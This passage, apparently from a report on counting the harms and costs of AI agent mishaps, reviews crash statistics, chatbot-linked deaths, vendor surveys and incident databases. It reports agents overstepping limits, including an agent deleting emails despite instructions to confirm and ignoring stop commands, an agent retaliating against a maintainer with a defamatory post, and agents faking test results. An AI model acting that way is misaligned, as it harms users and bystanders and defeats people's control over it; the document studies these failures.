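The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA rejected a proposal to add it in 2026, on the grounds that the order exists to find defects and that more data would add to the burden. But Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so anyone can calculate a rate:

*injury rate = injury crashes ÷ million miles driven*

Waymo reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles implies about 182 crashes. Human drivers on comparable roads had a rate of 3.77, which would have produced about 1,023 over the same distance, so Waymo claims 841 fewer. (The Los Angeles Times gives this as 841 people spared, but the figure is a number of crashes.)

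The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provides an outside check for an earlier period in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers cleaned up reports from 2021 to 2024 and read the crash descriptions to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those in about 50 million miles. The first row of the table shows the rates.

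| Outcome | Who calculated it | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash worth reporting to police | IIHS | About 1.3 | About 4.0 | 68% lower |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, but the two analyses aren't fully independent because both use Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%.

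Deaths are too rare for a comparison like this. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so on average they would have only about three over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo has also driven mostly in cities with mild weather.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to under six in 2026. Some of that drop probably comes from the 2025 amendment, which stopped requiring reports of many trivial bumps.

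Other companies' records don't allow the same comparison. Tesla's robotaxis had 43 reports on file by late November 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written partly with AI. Tesla claimed no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, but that excludes miles driven with a safety monitor. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, zero injuries is compatible with a rate as high as nearly one per million miles, which would be worse than Waymo's.

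The good data on driverless cars may not last. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, warn that reading crash descriptions by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Still, companies must by law report driverless-car crashes, and at least one operator publishes its mileage. There is no similar reporting duty or published measure of use for language-model agents, so nobody can say whether they harm people more or less often than the staff they replace.

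### Deaths involving driver assistance

Deaths involving driver assistance less clearly count as AI agent mishaps, because the human driver is supposed to be in control. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more deadly crashes in which federal filings listed one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems as engaged, meaning that it was on around the time of the crash. Tesla has redacted many of its crash descriptions. Wang and colleagues include a fatal Autopilot crash among their "high-autonomy" examples, so those examples are not limited to software agents. In that crash, the driver's hands had been on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip.

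The OECD's *US Court Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) records a judgment over a crash that killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury found Tesla one third responsible and the driver two thirds. Compensation for the harm came to about $129 million. Tesla owed a third of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages. An average cost per death based on the $243 million total would mostly reflect the punitive damages rather than the harm itself.

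### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and that the company had failed to protect him when he talked about suicide. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that most of the claims could proceed. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and several brought by other families, on terms they didn't publish.

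The boy's death and his long conversations with the chatbot are established. The claim that the chatbot caused his death remains an allegation because the parties settled before trial. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing.

Another death was more closely linked to an agent's action. A Meta chatbot with a human persona told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) classifies this as "Physical (death)".

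The Meta chatbot case is hard to classify under a definition based on action. It probably shouldn't count as an agent mishap, because the chatbot used no tool and the man made the journey himself. But Cursor's support bot also only sent words, and that case counted as a mishap. Inviting someone to a real address is arguably just as much an action. A reasonable person could therefore include the Meta case, and then the number of deaths would no longer be zero.

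However these deaths are counted, they shouldn't be averaged with losses from deleted databases. Age checks, limits on romantic role-play and a better response to talk of suicide might have protected Garcia's son, whereas narrower permissions and separate backups would not have. A firm can also learn very little from his death about the risk of letting an agent edit its booking system.

### Lesser harms in agent cases

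Agents' own actions have also done smaller kinds of harm to people, most commonly lost time. PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings while renters waited at the counter. In early 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent built with OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her email. It deleted more than 200 messages anyway, and she had to rush to her computer to stop it, according to TMTPost (2026). Wang and colleagues add that the agent had ignored repeated commands to stop. Gmail usually keeps deleted messages for 30 days, so she may have lost little more than an afternoon.

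Other losses were permanent. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, asked it to clear one project's temporary files, and it deleted a whole section of the user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Wang and colleagues report that recovery largely failed. TMTPost describes a similar loss in January 2026, when a space in a folder's path caused Antigravity to delete the wrong target. Command lines use spaces to separate items, so software can read a folder name containing a space as two names and delete the wrong one. Human programmers have long made this mistake too, but they are more likely to be looking at the command when they run it.

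Harm from exposed private data is harder to assess, because the people affected often don't know about it. According to Wang and colleagues, faulty login code written by Lovable's agent went out in more than 170 applications. Nobody has published how many people used those applications in total. In an older case, Amazon's Alexa recorded a Portland couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out only because the employee told them.

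Agents can also damage someone's reputation. After a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project rejected an agent's code because AI had written it, the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Taking such a post down may not end the harm, since search engines and other AI systems may already have copied it. Microsoft removed a false and defamatory answer from its Copilot chatbot, but the answer came back after three days.

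Agents can harm people who don't use them, like the gym member whom one removed from a waitlist. Wang and colleagues also describe how Amazon created listings for independent shops by scraping their websites without telling them. Some listings showed the wrong prices or stock, and the shops had to deal with the mistakes. Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. If each robotaxi delayed 50 people by 20 minutes, those people lost about 1,670 hours in total, and none of them would have had a reason to file a claim.

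No published study seems to have measured the distress or the unpaid hours that agent mishaps cause. Wang and colleagues recorded the consequences mentioned in press reports, but reporters seldom ask how long the repair took and hardly ever follow up a month later. A useful study would contact people soon after a mishap, have them log the hours they spend on repairs, and check later what they never recovered. It would also need a comparison group of people who lost files through their own mistakes or a broken disk, to show whether losing something like 15 years of family photographs is worse when an agent causes it.

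## What company surveys say incidents cost

Some company surveys put the average cost of AI incidents in the millions of dollars, but none of these averages is a cost per agent mishap. The surveys that cover agents specifically report how many firms had an incident but not how much they lost, and the surveys that report losses cover all kinds of AI. Nearly all of these surveys come from companies that sell protection against AI incidents or advice about them. No statistical office or university seems to have published a survey of what agent mishaps cost firms.

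### How many firms report an agent incident

At least five surveys asked specifically about agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that researches computer security, ran two of them, one for the company Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) and one for Zenity (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). Gravitee (2026), AvePoint (*The State of AI 2026*, 2026) and NeuralTrust (*The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, 2026) published the other three.

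| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Respondents | What counted | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Control of agents' logins and permissions | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | An incident related to an agent, past year | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Security and oversight of agents | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
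| Gravitee | Software for managing agents | 750 technology chiefs and vice presidents, December 2025 | A security or data privacy incident, "experienced or suspected", past year | 88% |
| AvePoint | Data governance and protection | 750 people responsible for data or AI, published 2026 | Any of seven kinds of "security breach due to AI agents", past year | 88.4% |
| NeuralTrust | Security for agents | 164 security leaders, August to September 2025 | A security incident related to agents, no period given | 19.5% |

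Gravitee's announcement ties its 88% figure to a survey of 750 people, but the figure can be misattributed to a separate group of 919. Shadow AI Watch describes that group as the participants behind Gravitee's longer report. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, the polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed the 750, with 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, at firms with at least 250 employees.

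Even the two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance differ by 18 points. They covered similar people a few months apart, and chance would explain a gap of only about 6 or 7 points between random samples of that size. Firms were probably adopting more agents during those months, but Gravitee's poll took place only about three months after NeuralTrust's, so growing adoption can hardly explain the difference between 19.5% and 88%, and the surveys' wording explains more of it.

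Gravitee's count includes firms that only suspected an incident, and a false alarm may take no more than an hour to check. According to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*, from the login software company FusionAuth, 65% of respondents had a confirmed incident related to AI and identity, 23% had a near miss, and 12% had neither. Counting near misses as incidents would raise FusionAuth's figure from 65% to 88%. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* gives a combined figure of 54% for confirmed breaches and near misses, based on 107 firms that chose to take part in June 2026.

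The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts From AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) reports on a survey of financial firms, paid for by Anjuna, another security company. In that survey, 20% of respondents knew of an AI security incident and another 21% didn't know whether they had had one, so the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 41%. If the questionnaire had offered only yes or no, the unsure respondents would have had to choose one.

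AvePoint and Osterman Research counted a firm if it had any of seven kinds of breach. Long lists produce high totals. If each kind independently affected one firm in five, 79% of firms would have at least one. Some of the seven kinds also aren't mishaps. Manipulation of agents by malicious or untrusted inputs affected 49.6% of respondents, and much of that is attack. Another kind, a lack of logs that made an incident harder to investigate, is a weakness in record-keeping rather than something an agent did.

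NeuralTrust asked a yes-or-no question and got by far the lowest rate, with 32 of 164 firms answering yes. One reason is that only 14% of the firms had agents in production, while 40% were running pilots and 46% had not started adopting them. Without the firms that hadn't started, the 32 would be about 36% of the sample. NeuralTrust claims in its summary that 72% of organizations have implemented agents or are scaling them, but its own survey results contradict this.

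Its breakdown of incidents has a similar fault. NeuralTrust reports that 68% of incidents involved prompt injection and labels the survey base as all 164 respondents. That would mean about 112 firms had a prompt injection, but only 32 had any incident. The percentage probably refers to those 32. If so, the 52% for unauthorized actions by agents, the category closest to an agent mishap, is about 17 firms.

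Sponsors benefit from high figures, because a firm that fears its agents is more likely to buy a tool for controlling them. Token Security and Zenity each paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The results may still be right, and NeuralTrust, which has the same commercial interest, published the lowest rate. The sponsors' interest is easier to see in how they describe the results. In the Zenity survey, 53% of respondents said that agents had exceeded their permissions and 8% said that agents never did. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone who hadn't said "never". Gravitee warned that 1.5 million agents were at risk of "going rogue", but that number is an estimate of agents that nobody monitors or secures, including any that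 have never done anything wrong.

Respondents can also undercount incidents, because they are unlikely to blame a missing file on an agent they don't know exists. In the survey for Token Security, 82% of respondents had discovered agents in their organization that they hadn't known about.

### How many agent incidents cost money

The survey for Token Security is the only one of the five that reports how many firms had an agent incident with an actual financial cost. It found data exposure in 61% of cases, disrupted operations in 43% and financial losses in 35%. The Alliance's press release lists these figures straight after the 65% without stating their survey base. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, they are shares of the organizations that had an incident. The share of all respondents that lost money is therefore:

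*0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 23%, or about 95 of 418 organizations*

In Token Security's own account, *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, Simko (2026) wrote that "one in three enterprises" was reporting financial losses. That overstates the share, because the 35% covers only organizations that had an incident. The losses were "direct or indirect financial costs", which would include the wages of an engineer who spent an afternoon on an incident. Among organizations with an incident, 41% had an agent take incorrect or unintended actions inside a business process. That is about 27% of all respondents, and it is closer to the definition of an agent mishap than the 65% that had any incident. Simko's incidents involved "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", however, so some may have involved ordinary automation with no language model.

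The Alliance also states that no respondent reported an incident without material business impact. That is odd, because security teams stop many incidents before they do damage. Perhaps the respondents counted only incidents that had harmed them, in which case the 65% is more alarming than it looks. Or the questionnaire may have prompted people to name some impact, which would make the 35% too high.

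The Alliance did not publish the size of these losses, so readers cannot tell a firm that lost $200 from one that lost $2 million.

### Surveys that report sums

Other surveys do give amounts, but for a much wider range of events. The best-known average, $4.4 million, comes from the accounting and consulting firm EY, which surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries (EY, 2025). All of them had some responsibility for AI at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The risk advisory company Kroll and the IT services company Infosys also asked about AI incidents in general. WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) is the most detailed of these surveys. Harris Poll conducted it online for WitnessAI, which sells AI security software.

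| Survey | Respondents | Events priced | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 975 senior executives, August and September 2025 | "AI-related risks" | Average loss of $4.4 million; 64% lost over $1 million |
| Infosys | 1,502 senior executives, published 2025 | "Problematic incidents" from company use of AI | Average loss of about $800,000 over two years |
| Kroll | Organizations worldwide | Security incidents involving AI applications or models | 27% had costs above $1 million |
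| WitnessAI | 300 US executives at firms with 1,000 or more staff, 11 May to 1 June 2026 | "AI-related security or operational incidents", past year | 21% put the worst at $1 million or more; 43% put the total at $2 million or more |
| NeuralTrust | 164 security leaders, August to September 2025 | An imagined major agent incident | 40% guessed $1 million to $10 million; 13% guessed more |

NeuralTrust's figures are the only ones in the table that concern AI agents, and they are estimates of hypothetical losses. The question began "If your organization suffered a significant AI agent–related incident", and most respondents had never had one. The report's summary omits this condition and says that 40% "estimate financial losses of $1–10 million", which reads as though the losses had already happened.

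EY's respondents reported losses that had actually happened, but few of these can have come from an agent's action. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, the most common problems were failure to comply with AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company that misses its carbon target because its AI systems use a lot of electricity has a real problem, but an agent's action didn't cause it. With a definition that broad, it isn't surprising that 99% of respondents reported a loss.

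It is also unclear how well the executives could estimate these losses. EY tested them on which controls suit five AI risks, and only 12% of them, including 11% of chief risk officers, got all five right. The test doesn't discredit the $4.4 million figure, because someone can know what an incident cost without knowing how to prevent the next one. But few companies would record the cost of a biased output or a missed sustainability goal in their accounts, so most respondents were probably giving rough estimates.

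Infosys' *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025) found that 95% of executives had experienced at least one type of problematic incident, including privacy violations and systemic failures (33% each), inaccurate or harmful predictions (32%), a lack of explainability (30%) and security breaches (27%). The average loss was much lower than in EY's survey, at about $800,000 over two years according to CIO Dive, or $400,000 a year. If EY's $4.4 million covers one year, it is 11 times as large. Part of the gap must come from EY's restriction to very large firms, and part from differences in what the two companies asked about.

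Springer Professional describes 77% of the damage in the Infosys survey as financial loss, 53% as reputational damage and 46% as legal consequences. These figures add up to 176%, so they are most likely the shares of companies that reported each kind of damage. Infosys also found that nearly 40% of AI projects had been cancelled or had failed to meet their objectives, and some respondents may have counted the money spent on those projects as an incident loss.

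Kroll reports that 76% of organizations had an incident over two years and that 27% had costs above $1 million. If the 27% refers to all organizations, about 36% of those with an incident had costs above $1 million. If it refers only to those with an incident, about 21% of all organizations did.

WitnessAI's survey has similar problems with the bases of its percentages, but it publishes its questions and cost bands, which most of the others don't. In it, 86% of respondents said they had "investigated" at least one AI-related incident, though an investigation may find that nothing went wrong. Only 70% were using or piloting agents, so at least 16% of respondents had investigated an AI incident at a firm with no agents, or none they knew of. The costs covered legal fees, remediation, fines and the lost value of intellectual property. The last of these is mostly guesswork, because the value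 of leaked designs depends on who obtained them and what they do next.

The answers also varied by rank. Among the 100 top executives, 28% estimated that their worst incident cost $1 million or more, compared with 18% of the 200 vice presidents. The groups are small enough that chance could account for much of the gap. If the gap is real, the vice presidents may not see the legal bills, or the executives may be repeating alarming summaries from their staff. Harris Poll could have learned more by questioning executives and vice presidents at the same firms.

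### Checking WitnessAI's figures against each other

WitnessAI asked about both the worst incident and the year's total, so readers can check the answers against each other. For the year's total, 22% of respondents reported $10 million or more (17% chose $10 million to $24.9 million and 5% chose $25 million to $50 million). For the worst incident, 9% reported $5 million or more (7% chose $5 million to $14.9 million and 2% chose $15 million or more).

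If both questions have the same survey base, at least 13% of respondents, or 39 of 300, must have had three or more costly incidents in a single year. Even if every firm with a worst incident of $5 million or more is among the 22% that reached $10 million, the remaining 13% reached that total without any incident that large. Two incidents of less than $5 million each can't add up to $10 million.

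The group is even larger when calculated from the lower bands. Some 43% of firms put their total at $2 million or more, but only 21% put their worst incident at $1 million or more. At least 22%, or 66 firms, must therefore have lost $2 million or more through three or more incidents that each cost under $1 million.

A bank with hundreds of AI projects could have a dozen expensive incidents a year and tell nobody, but this is hard to believe of more than a fifth of large American firms. The questionnaire asked for the "financial impact" of the worst incident and the "total estimated cost" of all of them, and respondents may have included monitoring software, staff or abandoned projects in the total. They may also have been guessing. Only 46% said that their chief financial officer models AI-specific risk, so many had no internal figure to look up. WitnessAI asked how many incidents each firm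 had investigated but reported only the share with one or more. Publishing the full counts could largely settle the matter.

The base for the 43% figure is also uncertain. WitnessAI's key findings give it as a share "of those surveyed", but a later page gives it as a share of "those who reported incidents". The second base would be about 258 firms, and 43% of that is 111 firms rather than 129. The test still works with the smaller base. About 57 firms would have totals of $10 million or more, and at most 27 would have had an incident of $5 million or more, so at least 30 would have needed three or more incidents to reach that total.

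WitnessAI doesn't publish an average, and its bands are too wide to supply a good one. The lowest possible average puts each firm with $2 million or more at the bottom of its band and everyone else at zero. The highest puts each firm at the top of its band and everyone else just under $2 million:

*lowest average = 0.21 × $2m + 0.17 × $10m + 0.05 × $25m ≈ $3.4 million*

*highest average = 0.21 × $9.9m + 0.17 × $24.9m + 0.05 × $50m + 0.57 × $2m ≈ $10 million*

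If the survey's percentages are based only on firms that had an incident, the average over all firms surveyed falls to between $2.9 million and $8.6 million. In every version of the estimate, the 5% of respondents in the top band, at most 15 people, account for between a quarter and over a third of the average. The typical firm looks quite different, because 57% of respondents either reported less than $2 million or gave no figure.

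WitnessAI states a sampling precision of plus or minus five percentage points. That margin accounts for chance in who answered, but not for executives misremembering a cost or misunderstanding the question.

### Why IBM's breach costs don't fit

Articles about AI risk sometimes cite a figure from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which uses Ponemon Institute research on organizations that have had a breach. The 2025 edition covered 600 organizations and put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million. The similarity to EY's $4.4 million is a coincidence.

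A data breach means that someone obtained or saw records without authorization. Most breaches begin with an outside attacker, who might use a stolen password or a fraudulent email. A runaway cloud bill would not count, and neither would the PocketOS deletion, because no outsider saw the data. The intrusion at Hugging Face probably would, but an average over hundreds of ordinary breaches is a poor guide to what it cost. Every organization in the sample had a breach, so the report doesn't measure how often breaches happen.

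Two of IBM's findings concern AI, but they don't measure agent mishaps either. In the 2025 edition, 13% of organizations reported a breach of an AI model or application. That could include an intruder stealing data through a chatbot, without the AI taking any harmful step on its own. IBM also found that breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organizations with a lot of "shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without approval) than at organizations with little or none. The tools may not have caused the difference, because a firm that doesn't know which tools its staff use may also be slow to notice an intruder, which would raise its costs. An employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot can also cause an expensive leak, but the harmful step is the employee's.

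IBM's method is still better than asking companies for a single total. The researchers add up the parts of each breach's cost, including detection, notification, response and lost business. The same approach would suit agent mishaps, using the headings of the cost ledger instead of the breach activities.

### Losses that nobody publicized

Company surveys have faults, but they capture incidents that reporters and courts miss. In the survey for Token Security, about 95 organizations reported an agent incident that cost them money within a year, several times the number of public agent cases with a stated sum. Even if two-thirds of them exaggerated or misunderstood the question, more than 30 would remain, from a sample of only 418. Unpublicized losses must be far more common than publicized ones, but the answers don't show whether they are usually large or small.

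The 23% can't reliably be applied to all companies. Security professionals whose firms have just had trouble with an agent are probably more willing to answer a survey about agents, and the Alliance doesn't claim that its sample is random. The percentage also counts a firm with one agent the same as a firm with a thousand, so it can't be used to work out a rate per agent or per task.

An official survey could avoid much of this, partly because a government has no product to sell. The British government already runs a yearly Cyber Security Breaches Survey, in which it asks randomly chosen businesses what their most disruptive breach cost. It could add a few questions about the last time an agent did something its owner didn't intend, covering how many hours the repair took, how much money was lost, and how much of it was recovered. Respondents would need a way to answer "nothing" or "don't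 know".

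## What incident databases record

Incident databases describe individual events that readers can look up, and the largest hold well over a thousand entries. Company surveys can't show what happened in any one case, but they include losses that nobody publicized, which the databases miss. The databases also contain almost no sums of money, and the few they do contain are in titles and descriptions, so they are hard to add up.

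### How PocketOS became two records

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor builds its entries from news articles, largely by software. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. One language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm from AI, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then sort each article in the same way, and the event gets the label that most of its articles have. When the event enters the monitor, another model writes its title, summary and labels from three articles, which the software picks by outlet ranking. These are written only once. The software keeps adding articles for four days, after which it is likely to treat new articles about the event as a separate event.

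The OECD entry for PocketOS lists the harm types as "Economic/Property" and "Reputational" and the affected parties as businesses and consumers, but gives no monetary amount. Its summary still describes "significant data loss", although Crane and Railway agree that the data was recovered. The model probably worked from articles written before the recovery, and the method has no step for updating summaries. The entry also puts PocketOS under "Real estate", most likely because the model classified "rental" as home rental. Anyone using the monitor to compare losses by industry would therefore count a car rental failure under real estate.

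People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports of the same event under one number. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe its contents as "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and warn that the database does not settle every factual claim. Its PocketOS record, *Incident 1469*, lists Cursor, Cursor's maker Anysphere, and Anthropic as the alleged developers, PocketOS and Crane as the alleged deployers, and PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses as the alleged victims.

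The description includes Railway's help in recovering the data, which makes it more accurate than the OECD's summary. But the record's three reports are all press articles and don't include Railway's own account. Software assigned the only classifications, using a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The labels list AI as the main cause, the harm as unintentional, and the problem as a "lack of capability or robustness", but none covers how much anyone lost.

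Wang and colleagues cite other titles in the database that do include sums of money. Incident 194 concerns an Australian dispatch bot that allegedly cost "millions". In Incident 1003, an attacker induced a trading agent to send 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. A program could extract such figures from the titles, but adding them up would combine an unverified claim with a theft.

### Four general databases compared

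Two other general collections are the AIAAIC Repository, whose editors also choose and describe events by hand, and MIT's tracker. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker uses a language model to relabel 1,600 incidents taken from the AI Incident Database.

| Database | What one entry is | Where entries come from | What it holds on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm | Submitted reports, grouped by editors | An optional financial-loss category, coded by hand for a minority of incidents |
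| OECD monitor | An incident or a hazard | Groups of news articles, sorted by language models | A harm label such as "Economic/Property" |
| AIAAIC Repository | An incident or a controversy | Public sources, chosen by hand | Harm labels |
| MIT tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database | The same reports, labelled again by a language model | A score for financial loss from 1 to 5 |

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closest to having a cost field. It rates ten types of harm, including financial loss, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), using criteria that include quantities. The scores could help someone find the larger losses, but adding them up would not give a cost. A model assigns the scores mostly from press reports, so a score is a guess when nobody has published a figure, as with PocketOS. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that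 compared the model's labels with those of human experts, but the pilot covered only 10 incidents, too few to show how well the model rates financial loss.

Hand-applied labels are probably more reliable, but few incidents have them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents labelled under the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's harm scheme, which has a category for financial loss. An older severity field in the AI Incident Database covers only 99 incidents, and coders rated 46 of them "negligible", meaning a minor inconvenience or expense. The database held 1,505 incidents by June 2026.

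The databases also differ in details that matter for estimating costs. In 2022, according to *Why We Need to Know More*, the AI Incident Database had fields for when an event began and ended, while AIAAIC gave only the year. Only the AI Incident Database could therefore show how long an outage lasted, which is often the best available clue to its cost.

Wang and colleagues looked at incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database. Only six were in both, so the two databases hold 30 distinct incidents. These counts allow a rough estimate of how many such incidents became public. The AI Incident Database includes six of AIAAIC's 20, or 30%. If it includes the same share of all public incidents of this kind, its 16 imply a total of about 53. The real total could be higher, because both databases draw on the press and so tend to include the same incidents.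 It could also be lower, because an incident might be in both databases but have "agent" in only one of its titles. The estimate leaves out incidents that nobody reported.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry because general incident databases were not designed with agents in mind. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record links to a source and quotes the passage that supports it. The team set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source.

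These rules make the registry easier to check than most collections, though a quotation only proves that someone made a claim. One person assigned or settled the labels. A second reviewed all of them but could see the first person's choices, so there is no measure of how often two people working separately would agree. The paper discloses that the team's employer sells agent-security products and so has an interest in the problem looking serious.

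The registry groups events by how they became public. The last two columns of the table cover only the 336 records in which a generative system, such as a language model, took the action itself. The row figures in those columns are sums of the figures the paper gives for each level of autonomy.

| How the event became public | All records | With realized harm | Generative system acted | With realized harm |
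|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| A failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| A vulnerability that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

The second row, the relevant one for agent mishaps, lists 92 failures without an adversary, 87 of them with realized harm. But 44 of these failures involve robotaxis and other machines that don't use generative AI, and in 10 more the AI system did not take the action itself. That leaves 38 failures, 34 of which harmed someone, over more than four years.

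"Harmed" also covers a wide range of outcomes. Replit's deletion of Lemkin's database counts as realized harm because the data was gone, even though he got it back. The registry had a field for the size of the financial loss, which could have separated such cases from expensive ones. Too few sources gave enough information to fill it, so Kumar and colleagues left it out of their analysis, along with a field for whether the harm could be reversed. This is probably the clearest evidence that the shortage of cost figures comes from the public reports themselves, since the registry was designed to record financial losses.

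### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81, or 24%, involved realized harm. It would be easy to read this as "agents cause harm 24% of the time", but the two quantities have different denominators:

*share of records = records with realized harm ÷ all records*

*failure rate = harmful failures ÷ all tasks that agents carried out*

The registry doesn't record tasks that agents complete correctly. Of its 336 records, 242 are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, mostly published by security researchers, and only three of these involved harm to anyone. Of the other 94 records, 78 (83%) involved harm. The overall share of 24% therefore mostly reflects how many harmless demonstrations researchers chose to publish. If they published another 100, the share would fall to about 19%, even if agents were no safer.

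The security research site embracethered.com is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realized harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records for agents that must ask for approval and in 54% of those for fully autonomous agents, but most of this gap comes from the mix of record types. Only two of the 25 approval records come from attacks in the wild or failures without an adversary. The rest are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm at any level of autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of record types, the shares were 41% for approval agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Approval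 steps may still prevent a lot of harm, but the registry can't show it because near misses rarely become public.

Even if the number of tasks agents carry out were known, dividing the 34 harmful mishaps by it would give a rate far too low, because most mishaps never become public, as the Token Security survey suggested.

### Cyera's collection

Halamish and Tokarev assembled a larger set for Cyera. They gathered 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026, using the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, AI-safety research, the security press and online threads. The records yielded 344 verified cases of what they call "agent-inflicted damage", 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

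Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned the data, picked out the relevant cases and grouped them, and the researchers then reviewed and adjusted the results by hand. This kind of review is good at removing cases that don't belong but much worse at finding cases the model wrongly rejected, unless someone also checks a sample of the roughly 6,900 rejected records. The article doesn't mention such a check.

The article divides the cases into three categories: poor access control (59), exposure of data and secrets (22), and real-world damage (137). These add up to 218, which matches neither the 344 nor the 188. The categories may overlap, so that 188 cases produced 218 labels, or they may cover only some of the 344. A later passage gives 18 cases instead of 22 for what seems to be the data category. These discrepancies make any percentage based on the counts unreliable, though they don't mean that the cases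 are invented.

The 137 cases of real-world damage do add up:

| Type of damage | Cases | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 | Databases, files, project histories and cloud systems |
| Disruption of services or physical operations | 30 | Outages, stalled robotaxis |
| Silent loss of integrity | 23 | Made-up records, faked test results |
| Financial harm | 19 | Runaway bills, trading losses |

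The 19 financial cases leave out deletions and outages, which also cost money. There may be fewer than 19 distinct cases, since the $47,000 loop probably appears at least twice. Silent failures may be the most interesting group for costs, because the expense of a false record grows until someone notices it and can start repairing it.

Some of the examples in Cyera's article aren't agent mishaps. It includes the exposure of 3.7 million customer records at the retailer Sears, which it attributes to badly configured storage or access controls. The leak was serious, but it could have happened without an agent doing anything. Cyera has a commercial reason to define the problem broadly, and the article ends with a list of controls that companies should have before they deploy agents.

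### What two academic studies add

Wang and colleagues studied how people lose control of AI systems. They sorted their 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, which can overlap, and two of these bear directly on costs. In 60 incidents people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved highly autonomous systems. In 42 incidents the people affected couldn't undo or correct the harm. The team also found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database both omit two details that would help with attribution, namely whether there was an approval step and how many actions the agent took after a person last gave it input.

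The search missed some relevant events. A check of 280 of the 2,775 records it passed over found 23 that belonged in the collection. If that sample is typical, the search missed about 230 events, a third as many as the 695 it kept.

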